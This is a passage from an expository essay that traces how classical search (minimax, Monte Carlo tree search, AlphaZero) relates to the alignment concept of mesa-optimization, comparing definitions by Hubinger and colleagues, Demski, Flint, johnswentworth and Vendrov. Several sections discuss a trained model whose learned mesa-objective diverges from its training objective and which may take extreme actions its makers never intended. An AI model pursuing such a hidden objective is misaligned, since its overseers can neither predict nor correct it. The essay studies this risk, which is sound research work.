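plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term is the squared error of the value output, v. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term adds up π × log p over the moves, and it is smallest when the policy matches the search. In the example it is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the policy changed to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

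The next time AlphaZero searches a similar position, it will look at the queen move first. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this as distilling the search's improved policy into the network, which then guides the next search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in MuZero. The cycle resembles test incorporation because what the program learns by testing moves goes into the part that proposes them, but the trained policy comes with no guarantee.

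The search may also be wrong. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says that the search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a policy can score better on the search's estimates without playing the game better. If the network overrates the positions after the queen move, the search will give that move too many visits and the policy will learn to prefer it. The results of finished games can correct this error. If the queen move keeps losing, training will lower the values that made it look good.

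In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, which supports Newell and Simon's view that the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence. The programs also used different evaluation functions and hardware, so the match does not show how much of the difference came from the search method.

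Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, while minimax passes the largest ones up the tree. Suppose three positions are all really worth 0, but the network scores them −0.1, 0 and 0.3. Their average is about 0.07, but a player choosing the highest would expect 0.3. Minimax can still work with a neural network, however. Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation in 2020, as announcements cited in *ChessQA* (2025) show, and kept using alpha-beta search.

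### How well these searches fit generate-and-test

| | Minimax with alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a legal move now | a legal move now | a legal move now |
| Generator | the rules list the moves | the rules list the moves; UCT divides the visits | the rules list the moves; the policy helps divide the visits |
| Evaluation | the worst outcome the opponent can force, as scored at the end of each line | the average result of random games | the average of the network's values and any final results |
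| Memory | the current line, alpha and beta, and often a table of positions | a tree with visits and results | a tree with visits, values and probabilities; the trained weights |
| End and result | the chosen depth or time limit; the move with the best value | the time limit; often the most-visited move | the time limit or number of simulations; the most-visited move in matches |

Minimax fits generate-and-test well if the candidates are moves and the whole tree below each move is its test. Alpha-beta fits slightly less well, because testing one move involves the scores of others. The candidate could also be a complete strategy, a plan that includes an answer to every reply. If White had three first moves, Black had two replies to each, and White had three answers to each reply, there would be 3 × 3² = 27 strategies. Minimax would then be searching for a solution as well as testing moves.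 Newell and Simon's remark is closer to how programs play, since programs make one move, wait for the reply and search again.

In Monte Carlo tree search, generating and testing are harder to separate. The program lists its candidate moves at the start but keeps testing all of them until time runs out. It uses the results so far to decide which move to test next, and it may choose the move to play by how many tests each has received. The program still generates options, evaluates them and picks one, but no part of it makes a final judgment on a single candidate.

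AlphaZero uses a single network with two outputs: a policy, which assigns probabilities to moves, and a value, which scores positions. This seems to be the closest match to generate-and-test, although the two outputs share a network and the policy doesn't produce the list of moves. The policy can also suggest a move without any search. If AlphaZero simply played the most probable move, it would use what it had learned from millions of searches without running one. There is some evidence that strong chess networks look ahead internally, but that is a separate question.

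### Where the objective is stored

Suppose again that the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won. How much of each program would have to change depends on where it stores its objective.

Shannon's program represents the aim of the game mainly in its evaluation function, which gives the king 200 points. The other terms are mostly guesses about what helps to achieve that aim. A queen is worth 9 because queens help to give checkmate. If the rules were changed so that a player won by being checkmated, an extra queen might be a disadvantage. A programmer could easily reverse the king's value but would have to work out the other numbers again. In a type B program, the filter that favours checks and captures might also need changing. Shannon noted that altering the numbers could easily change the program's style of play, so the same search can serve different preferences.

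In Monte Carlo tree search with random games, the rule that scores finished games defines the program's objective. Reversing that rule and discarding the old tree is enough to reverse the objective. The moves in the random games aren't chosen to help either side, so nothing else in the program depends on who wins.

In AlphaZero, the rules score finished games, but most simulations stop earlier and use the network's value estimates. If someone changed only the rules for winning, simulations that reached the end of a game would be scored under the new rules. The network would still give high values to positions that were good under the old rules, and its policy would still propose the old moves, until training on many new games corrected both outputs. The rules determine the objective AlphaZero learns, but during play that objective is mostly in the learned values, and no single number in the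 network represents it.

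## How mesa-optimization came to be defined as internal search

A*, minimax and AlphaZero clearly search, but whether a trained network does depends on the definition of search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an *optimizer* as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" and "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", where the system explicitly represents that function. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that meets this definition, and its *mesa-objective* is the function it uses to choose among those elements.

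### What the definition requires

The search space is the set of candidates. Hubinger and colleagues give outputs, policies, plans and strategies as examples and add "or similar", which allows almost anything. They do not specify how the system produces candidates, how many it must consider or what it stores between them. Hill climbing, beam search and A* can therefore all qualify, although they differ on each of these points.

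An optimizer searches for high-scoring candidates but does not have to find the best one. The hill climber that got stuck with ten crossing wires was still optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues call such optimizers *local optimization processes* and count nearly all current methods of training neural networks among them.

The explicit objective is the vaguest part of the definition. In the circuit program, the objective would be a few lines of code that count crossing wires and add a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues do not say what would correspond to those lines in a network, and their glossary uses "internally-represented" where the main text uses "explicitly represented". A system with an explicit objective must also search to meet the definition. As *Selection vs Control* points out, an ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature but doesn't compare alternatives before it turns on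 the heating.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. The two people in the earlier example both opened bicycle locks out of sight, but only the one listening for clicks was searching. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer was the optimizer, having searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers. Training searches for weights that label pictures well, but the finished network generally labels pictures without searching.

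Defining optimizers by behaviour alone would make the category useless, because an observer can always find some objective that a system appears to maximize. For a bottle cap, the objective could be a function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that one could infer from a system's behaviour its *behavioral objective*, and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search.

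Hubinger and colleagues' clearest examples of optimizers are learning algorithms, which search through settings of the weights, and planning algorithms, which search through plans. Another of their examples is TreeQN, a neural network that Farquhar and others described in 2018. TreeQN learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each action. To do this, it predicts the situations that various actions would lead to, represents them in an internal code, and arranges them in a tree. Its designers built this tree search into the network, so TreeQN is an optimizer by design. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a flexible enough ordinary network, trained for the same purpose, could come to run a similar algorithm without anyone building it in, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

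The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems. The closest existing work they knew of was on networks that learn how to learn, whose makers claimed the networks ran their own learning procedures.

### Where the definition came from

The definition closely resembles generate-and-test, but none of the 35 works in the paper's reference list is by Newell or Simon, and none is a textbook on search. The list does include the AlphaZero and TreeQN papers, which are a documented link to programs that use classical search, though not to the theory. Newell and Simon could still have influenced the definition indirectly, since students of computer science learn about search without reading the 1975 lecture. But the works that Hubinger and colleagues cite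 on the meaning of optimization belong to a different and more recent discussion.

That discussion goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which proposes a measure of how strongly a mind or other process steers the world towards what it prefers. The measure uses a set of possible outcomes ranked by preference, and the fraction of them that rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred. The *optimization power*, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one divided by that fraction. If one code in a thousand opens a bicycle lock, opening it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

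Opening the lock counts as 10 bits of optimization whether the owner tried every code, listened for clicks or read the code from a slip of paper. Yudkowsky's measure applies to results, so it doesn't require the system to search internally. But it does require knowing the system's preferences, which an observer usually has to infer. Yudkowsky therefore added that describing a system as an optimizer is justified only if it improves predictions. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads doesn't improve the prediction.

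Daniel Filan challenged definitions based on results in a 2018 essay, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which Hubinger and colleagues cite for their own bottle-cap example. One such definition says that a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. By this definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, since the water might spill or evaporate without it. A person's liver also optimizes for that person's income, because someone without a working liver would not earn much. One could answer the bottle-cap case with Yudkowsky's remark about the coin, since a cap's behaviour is easy to predict from its shape. This reply works less well for a liver, which is much harder to describe.

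Filan later noticed that the same test can also fail in the opposite direction, as *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* explains. For example, a robot might plan how to water a garden while a neighbour stands ready to do the job equally well if the robot breaks down. Removing the robot would leave the garden no drier, so the robot would fail the test even though it plans.

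Looking inside the system avoids both mistakes but doesn't specify what to look for. Hubinger explained the choice of search in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. Hubinger called optimization notoriously hard to define and described the 2019 definition as "very mechanistic" compared with two alternatives: the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a system as having goals if this helps to predict it, and a definition by Alex Flint.

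Hubinger gave several reasons for defining mesa-optimization as internal search. When a system selects from a large space by some criterion, that criterion strongly influences what the system does, so it matters whether people would approve of it. Search is also fairly simple and works in many situations, so training could plausibly find it. Finally, describing the mechanism lets researchers ask how likely training is to produce it.

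Filan objected that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour, and that researchers know little about what goes on inside them. Hubinger agreed with both points but replied that networks can behave the same way in training and differently later, like the door-seeking and red-seeking maze agents from the first section. Training produces one or the other depending on what kinds of internal structure it favours, which a purely behavioural definition leaves out.

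This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but not for focusing on search in particular, because a network without any search could also learn to head for red things. The case for focusing on search rests on the claim that training will tend to produce it, and the argument for that claim again uses Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits.

### When search pays for itself

Hubinger and colleagues describe optimization power as the number of times an optimizer can cut the search space in half. Halving a set of 1,000 codes about ten times leaves one, so the number is the same as before, but the emphasis has moved from how rare a good outcome is to how far a process has narrowed its options.

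They argue that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from either of two sources. Training can supply them by building good habits into the network, or the network can supply them by searching when it meets a task. Let P be the number of bits that training can supply, N the number of different kinds of task, and x the number of bits that the network supplies by searching on each task. Producing a network that can search this well uses up f(x) of the training bits. If each kind of task needs completely different behaviour, training has to divide the remaining bits among them, and each task gets

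(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and spending 200 of them produces a network that adds 10 bits of its own on every task.

| Kinds of task | Bits per task without search | Bits per task with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 + 10 = 90 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

Habits work better when there are few kinds of task, but search works better once there are more than 20, because the network can apply all 10 of its own bits to whichever task it faces. This fits the paper's examples, in which simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, while the best programs for chess and Go had a tree search built in.

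A second argument is that a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver even when the training data contains only one maze. A preference for fast networks would work against this, because searching takes longer than following a memorized route.

Hubinger and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is that producing a network that can search takes about the same effort however varied the tasks are. The earlier sections give a reason to doubt this, since search depends on a suitable generator and evaluation, which can differ greatly between tasks.

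Even so, the trade-off is old. Newell and Simon held that a solver has to search only when its knowledge runs out, and test incorporation turns a slow search into a fast procedure with a narrower use. Here, habits from training serve as the knowledge. Yudkowsky also came close to the idea of two levels in 2008. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that the programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue made a one-time effort, while the machine had to optimize each game separately. The 2019 paper cites the essay only for its measure of optimization, so this looks like a resemblance rather than a documented source.

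Earlier writers had called a mesa-optimizer an "optimization daemon", a term that Hubinger and colleagues trace to discussions of evolution and human nature. They replaced it because "daemon" made the optimizer sound too much like a person, and they took "mesa" from a proposal for an opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer works one level above the training process, by improving how it trains, and a mesa-optimizer works one level below.

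### What changed from the classical theory

Newell and Simon defined a problem by a generator and a test that a solution either passes or fails. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer instead uses an objective function that gives scores. Shannon's chess program had already used scores in 1950, but the 2019 definition made them part of what an optimizer is. A safe-cracker has no reason to continue once the safe opens, but a system maximizing a score can usually still raise it. One danger Hubinger and colleagues describe is that a system trying to maximize its mesa-objective might take extreme actions, far outside what its makers intended.

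The source of the test changed as well. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist each expression that it had to prove, and could check its proofs against the same rules. A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective instead comes from training, which produces whatever objective happened to lead to good results on the training tasks. This objective may differ from the *base objective*, which people chose for training.

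Newell and Simon distinguished the task environment from the problem space, which allowed for a mismatch between the two, and they used the distinction to explain why people approach the same puzzle differently. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective, but they treat it as a safety problem, since the better the system is at searching, the worse the results may be.

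In the classical case, the programmers also knew how their program worked. To find out whether a network is a mesa-optimizer, researchers have to reconstruct its algorithm from the weights and know what they are looking for. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that this would be hard, partly because the available tools were limited and partly because optimizers had "no general and precise definition". *Defining optimization*, an undated page on a research group's wiki, calls the problem still open and lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases.

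The purpose of the idea changed most. Newell and Simon proposed search as an empirical claim about how intelligent systems solve problems, so a system that solved hard problems in another way would be evidence against it. The 2019 definition is meant to identify systems that might be dangerous, so it fails if it leaves out dangerous systems or includes too many harmless ones. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real concern is a system pushing towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

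### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in June 2019 in response to the new definition. It argues that the common idea of an optimizer, which comes partly from Yudkowsky, mixes selection and control. *Selection* means constructing options, getting feedback on how good each one is, and returning one of them. Simulated annealing is a typical example. Bad options it tries along the way do no harm, because only the one it returns counts.

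*Control* means steering along the single path that actually happens. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor signals to adjust its course, but it can't fly several routes and keep the best. Each adjustment affects the result and limits what the missile can do next. A thermostat is a simple controller, and Demski compares plants to very complicated thermostats. By this account, the 2019 definition covers selection but not control.

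The distinction between selection and control affects how to measure optimization power. In selection, the options and the objective are given, so an observer can compare the chosen option with a random one. A controller produces only one outcome, so the observer has to imagine what else could have happened, and often has to guess the objective too.

Demski counts the gambler at the slot machines, whose problem gave rise to the UCT rule, as a controller because every pull has real consequences. A chess program's tree search is selection because its moves are only simulated. Over a whole game against a real opponent, the program can't take back a move, so it is a controller with a selection process inside. Demski considers this design the best way known to build a powerful controller.

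Such a program selects among plans in a model of the world, but control takes place in the world itself. A plan that scores well in the model can fail in practice if the model is wrong. This suggests that being good at selection does not guarantee being good at control, or vice versa.

Demski did not find an exact boundary between selection and control. The best candidate was that selection works offline, where only the final result matters, while control works online, where every step matters. Natural selection doesn't fit, because it seems a clear case of selection but happens in the real world, as organisms live and die. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski called explicit search the standard requirement for a mesa-optimizer and argued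 for dropping it.

### Generate, evaluate and refine

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) still treated search as central but doubted that anyone had defined it well. They noted that most people would agree that A* and Monte Carlo tree search are forms of search, but that people disagree about evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. All four tend to generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the set of possible solutions. They compared this pattern to Demski's selection.

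The 2022 pattern is closer than the 2019 definition to Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis, which was about generating structures and *progressively modifying* them. The word "refine" in the 2022 pattern adds a requirement that the 2019 definition lacks. Under the 2019 definition, a program that scores a thousand plans in a fixed order and returns the best would be an optimizer, even though no score affects which plan it scores next.

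NicholasKees and janus did not think that this three-step pattern covers all search, because people often look for constraints on a solution before looking for the solution itself. For example, almost any plan for a long journey will include booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. The General Problem Solver planned the trip from Pittsburgh to Menlo Park in much the same way, by turning whatever was missing into a new goal. The classical theory was already broader than the pattern that its successors took from search algorithms.

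### Flint's behavioural definition

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) returns to behaviour as the basis for defining optimization, but without relying on how unlikely or how valuable an outcome is. It defines an *optimizing system* as a physical process that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from a much wider range of starting points, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so when something disturbs it.

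One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly changes the guess to bring its square closer to 2. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next steps will bring it back down towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint notes that this kind of tolerance always has limits. Changing the guess to −3, for example, would send this program to the negative root.

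A group of people building a house from a blueprint is also an optimizing system, because the builders will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because although the water stays where it is, nothing brings back any that gets out.

Flint applies the term "optimizing system" to the whole system, including whatever is changing, and doubts that one can always pick out a part that does the optimizing. For example, a person working to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy. Flint compares asking whether the person's liver is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

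The definitions give different results for some simple cases.

| | Hubinger and colleagues | Demski | Flint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | not an optimizer | neither | not an optimizing system |
| Ball rolling into a valley | not an optimizer | neither | a weak optimizing system, with the valley |
| Thermostat | not an optimizer | control | an optimizing system, with the heated room |
| Growing tree | not an optimizer | control | an optimizing system, with its surroundings |
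| Computer running gradient descent | an optimizer | selection | an optimizing system |

The difference is clearest with trees. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants follow simple rules that evolution selected in advance, so nothing in a plant searches. But a tree that loses a branch will grow towards its full size again, and one cut off at the base may grow a new trunk. Flint therefore considers a tree a very robust optimizing system, although no part of it represents a goal.

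Flint also asks about a system's *retargetability*, which is whether a small physical change could give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. A robot that carries a vase to one place may need only a few changes in its memory to carry it to another. No tiny change to a ball will make it roll to a different place in the valley. One would have to alter the DNA in all of a tree's cells to give it leaves of another shape. Retargetability describes behaviour, but it suggests something about structure, because a system is easiest to retarget when it stores its goal in one place.

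Flint's definition is harder to use for finding search inside a network. NicholasKees and janus point out that an image classifier takes any of a huge range of possible pictures and reduces it, layer by layer, to a single label. Inside the network, this looks like movement towards a small target, but few people would call it the kind of optimization that worries them.

Readers of *Selection vs Control* disagreed about how the two approaches fit together. One proposed that every system that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another replied that search relies on a model of the world, so a system with a bad enough model could keep searching without moving anything outside itself towards a target.

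## Which assumptions of classical search the definition keeps

johnswentworth wrote the essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) after discovering, in discussions of learned search, that many other researchers pictured "babble and prune", in which a system produces whole candidate solutions and discards the unpromising ones. "Babble and prune" is another name for generate-and-test, and johnswentworth had meant something broader.

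The 2019 definition allows both readings, because people who know the classical programs tend to read more into "search" than it requires. The table lists six assumptions they can add in this way.

| Assumption | In the classical work | In the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates are possible solutions | part of Newell and Simon's definition of a problem, but not true of all their programs | the examples suggest it, but "or similar" leaves room for others |
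| Evaluation is separate from generation | part of the same definition, and of Bennett and Dietterich's starting point | requires an objective function, but no separate generator |
| The goal is explicit and replaceable | true of A* and the aim of the General Problem Solver | requires an explicit goal, but not a replaceable one |
| Options come one after another | Newell and Simon argued for it | no such requirement |
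| The system tries options in a model before it acts | part of Newell and Simon's account of people | requires internal search, but no model of the world |
| Search gives a system a coherent goal | no such claim, since people supplied the goals | not in the definition, but the paper assumes it |

### Candidates as possible solutions

Someone planning a trip to the supermarket rarely compares complete plans. In an example from johnswentworth, the planner knows of a dozen shops in different places, so the choice of shop can wait. Free time is scarce, so the planner looks at the calendar first. Frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests going late in the day. The planner then picks a shop close to wherever they will be at that time.

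With 30 possible times, 12 shops and 10 routes, there are 30 × 12 × 10 = 3,600 complete plans, but someone who chooses the time, then the shop, then the route considers at most 30 + 12 + 10 = 52 options. The burglar with the clicking safe saved work in the same way. The method works only if the planner can judge a time without knowing the shop. If most shops were shut for most of the week, choosing the time first could leave the planner with no open shop.

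Chess players also think about things that are not moves, such as threats, an example NicholasKees and janus give. Any successful plan has to deal with a serious threat, so finding such a threat rules out many plans at once. A player may also think in terms of a "pin", in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The concept applies anywhere on the board, so it compresses many positions into one idea. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. NicholasKees and janus take this as a sign that the masters' concepts leave out most possible arrangements.

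If a network searched over threats and pins, researchers who looked inside it for a list of moves might find none and wrongly conclude that it did not search. This is a serious objection to the assumption that candidates are possible solutions, but a weaker one to the classical theory, because Newell and Simon let the problem space contain whatever the solver could represent. The Logic Theorist's list contained subproblems, and the person who worked out that R is odd in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT had found a constraint, not a solution.

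The wording of the 2019 definition fits these cases less well, because it describes a search for elements that score high on an objective, and "R is odd" has no such score. But Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how many times a system halves the search space, and learning that R is odd halves the number of possible values of R. Their measure therefore covers searches over constraints, even though their examples of candidates are all things a system might return.

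Some enumeration usually remains. In a comment on the essay, Leon Lang pointed out that the computer behind an app showing which shops are open has to go through a database of shops, even though the app seems to need no babbling. The author replied that enumeration is fine once the problem is small. Trying options at random scales very badly as the number of separate choices grows, so most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones.

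### Generating and evaluating as separate steps

*Bogosort* is a joke method for sorting a pack of cards by shuffling it until a check shows that the cards are in order. It is generate-and-test in its purest form, because only the test uses any information about what a sorted pack looks like. Ten cards have 3,628,800 possible orders, and bogosort needs about that many shuffles on average. Inserting each card into its place among those already sorted takes at most 45 comparisons and needs no final check.

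Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses bogosort to question the argument that training favours search because search programs are short. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, and also one of the worst. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and understand, and computing time usually costs less than a programmer's time. A network, however, has a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, and training selects the weights that perform best within that limit. Any computation the network uses to evaluate options is unavailable for making a better first guess.

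On this argument, efficient networks would build knowledge of good answers into the part that proposes them, as test incorporation does. Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to learn, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Such tasks have no shortcuts, so a network loses little by searching.

Efficiency doesn't have to remove the evaluation altogether, however. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on johnswentworth's essay, describes someone fitting a line to a set of points. The person recognizes the type of problem, remembers a formula that gives the best line directly, judges that it will work here, and applies it. The person accepted the only proposal, but would have rejected it and thought of something else if there had been too many variables for the formula to be practical.

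A solver can thus keep a separate evaluation that hardly ever rejects anything. In ordinary cases, it would behave like a solver with no evaluation. The two would differ only when the first proposal was bad, so an experiment to detect a separate evaluation would need to include such cases.

The 2019 definition counts a network as an optimizer only if it searches for candidates that score high on an explicitly represented objective. If training moved the whole test into the generator, the network would no longer be an optimizer, even if it produced the same answers. A network that kept an evaluation but rarely used it would still qualify if it met these conditions.

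### How many candidates make a search

For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations, is at the low end of this scale because it computes the answer without evaluating any alternatives. For example, given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2y = 6, so y is 3 and x is 7.

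johnswentworth defines *general-purpose search* by what goes in and what comes out. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every problem, and it need not evaluate any plans along the way. Evaluating the consequences of a plan is how someone outside can tell whether the search is working.

| Method | Candidates evaluated | On Vendrov's scale | Under johnswentworth's definition |
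|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every option | all of them, if necessary | search | search, but very inefficient |
| A* or gradient descent | often millions | central examples of search | search |
| A person solving a hard problem | perhaps a few dozen | not very search-like | search, mostly through subproblems and analogies |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | none | not search | depends on whether linear equations are a broad enough range |
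| A thermostat | none | the clearest case of non-search | not search, since it returns no plan |

A system's place on the scale also depends on how much its evaluations contribute to the result. Vendrov would not call a network very search-like if it ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers and then acted, because the result would depend mostly on whatever set the starting point and the error signal. *Selection vs Control* suggests why methods fall at different places on this scale. If checking an option takes no resources, a solver can check them all. The more resources checking takes, the more carefully the solver has to choose what to check. If checking is impossible, it has to produce one good option without trying any.

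Both definitions have trouble with borderline cases. Vendrov objected that johnswentworth's would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, and another reader thought it would include a *lookup table*, a stored list of answers. In the discussion under Vendrov's post, johnswentworth replied that methods for only a small number of problems don't count. The definition then depends heavily on the word "broad", since there are infinitely many sets of linear equations but they are all one kind of problem.

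According to johnswentworth, the broader meaning is also the one that artificial intelligence researchers have traditionally used. Newell and Simon's work partly supports this. They counted the method that turned 5x + 3 = 2x + 18 into x = 5 as search, though as an unusual case with trials and no errors, and Gauss-Jordan elimination extends that method to several unknowns. But their definition of a problem also required a generator and a test, which a definition based only on inputs and outputs leaves out.

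Vendrov and johnswentworth disagree mostly because they use the word "search" to answer different questions. Vendrov wants to know whether a network has enough compute to search, which depends heavily on the number of candidates, and whether it would fail badly in new situations. He suspects, as an intuition, that search is more brittle than control at the same level of ability. Johnswentworth cares most about whether a system can take on goals it has never had before. The number of candidates matters much less for that, since people evaluate few options and can still take on a wide variety of jobs.

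They also disagreed about what training favours, which choosing a definition cannot settle. In johnswentworth's view, a compact procedure needs fewer of a network's weights and leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov answered that training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq suggested in a comment that the two preferences might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a lot if true.

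After reading johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov came to think it much more likely that training would produce something like A*, despite the resources it requires. An argument about where heuristics come from changed Vendrov's mind, and it also bears on whether a search can be given a new goal.

### Explicit and replaceable goals

A* takes the start and the goal as inputs, so one program can plan a route between any two towns on its map. The 2019 definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, but does not require the objective to be replaceable, although readers often assume that it is. Shannon's chess program had an explicit objective that was hard to replace, because its evaluation function was open to inspection but a new aim would have meant reworking most of the numbers in it.

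The main reason to expect learned search to be retargetable is that large problems contain smaller ones. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. As johnswentworth points out, a procedure that accepts any start and goal can call itself on these smaller problems, but one that can only look for routes to Seattle can't find the route to Sacramento. Even a network with a single final goal might therefore learn a search that accepts many goals.

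NicholasKees and janus add an argument from *modularity*, the division of a system into parts that affect one another only through a few connections. Programmers divide code into functions so that a change in one place doesn't break everything else. Training changes a network a little at a time, so it might also tend to produce parts that can change without damaging the rest. A search procedure with a separate place for its goal would be one such part. This is a guess about training, and the argument doesn't rule out that training could reach a good solution with its parts thoroughly mixed.

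Fast searches rely on heuristics, which can depend on the goal, as AlphaZero's policy does. If most of a network's skill comes from goal-dependent heuristics, replacing the goal may leave a search that performs poorly at any goal.

In the essay, johnswentworth replies that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person does well to fix the time first whether planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, and straight-line distance helps a driver reach any town. A system can also produce new heuristics by *relaxation*, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, whose length is the familiar estimate h.

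Relaxation also explains why A* can rely on such estimates. Any path that respects the walls is still allowed without them, so removing the walls never makes the best path longer. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true length, which is the condition A* needs.

A heuristic that never overestimates can still be useless. Suppose the driver now wants to minimize tolls instead of distance. Straight-line distance no longer works as an estimate, since a town five miles away may cost nothing to reach. If the driver ignores the roads again and imagines travelling straight there, the estimated toll is zero from everywhere, which is never too high but gives no guidance. Switching this search from distance to tolls is much harder than switching it from one town to another. Calling a search "retargetable" is therefore incomplete without saying which goals it can accept.

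*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an earlier essay by the same author, proposes finding the search process inside a trained network and giving it a goal that people have chosen. The range of goals matters for this proposal because a network could meet the 2019 definition and still be a bad candidate if its heuristics suited only its old goal. In a search that calls itself, people would also have to change the overall goal while leaving the subgoals free to vary, because a search that looked for the same thing at every level could not break a problem into parts.

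### One option after another

Newell and Simon's argument for serial search does not fit a transformer very well. As a rough illustration, Vendrov describes a network limited in one forward pass to 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and to 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A person has different limits, and can keep thinking for hours but seems to follow one line of thought at a time.

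Suppose that evaluating one chess position takes five of those steps, with 100,000 multiplications and additions in each. The network could evaluate 1,000 positions in parallel, with only 100 bytes of memory for each, and do this ten times in a row, for 10,000 evaluations in all. In training, AlphaZero used only 800 simulations per move, but it used the results of earlier simulations to decide where to look next. The network could use earlier results to choose new positions only nine times, so it has far too few steps for AlphaZero's search, even though it has more than enough evaluations. Beam search would suit the network better because it needs only one round for each level of the tree.

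According to NicholasKees and janus, a transformer's layers do not share weights, and no layer can pass information back to itself. If a search used the same evaluation in ten rounds, training would have to produce it ten separate times in different parts of the network. This weakens the argument that search is compact, because the network cannot reuse one evaluation function the way a short program can.

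The 2019 definition allows parallel search because it does not require a system to try its options in order. Newell and Simon's deeper point, that a system must choose which options to examine, still applies when the search is parallel. In a tree with ten branches at each position, 1,000 evaluations cover every position at the third level, but the tenth level has ten billion. The network therefore still has to select which positions to examine, in large batches.

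The limit applies to a single forward pass, but some systems carry results over from one pass to the next. Recurrent networks do this by feeding some of their results back into themselves. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to make mesa-optimizers more likely, because a system that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. Vendrov accepted the usefulness of calling a search on smaller problems as a strong reason to expect learned search, but only in recurrent networks. A language model gets extra steps by writing text and reading it in later passes, so part of its search may appear in the text.

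Hubinger and colleagues speculated that, because searching takes time, a mesa-optimizer is never the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem. Even if that is true, it does not rule out search in real networks, because ordinary training does not find the smallest possible circuit.

### Trying options before acting

A chess program can try out a move without making it because it has an exact model of the game. A person planning errands can do the same with a rough model of the city. The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires the search to be internal but does not mention a model of the world. A system that scored ten possible sentences for grammar and returned the best could qualify without predicting anything. But their main example is a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans, and many readers take the definition to mean this kind of search.

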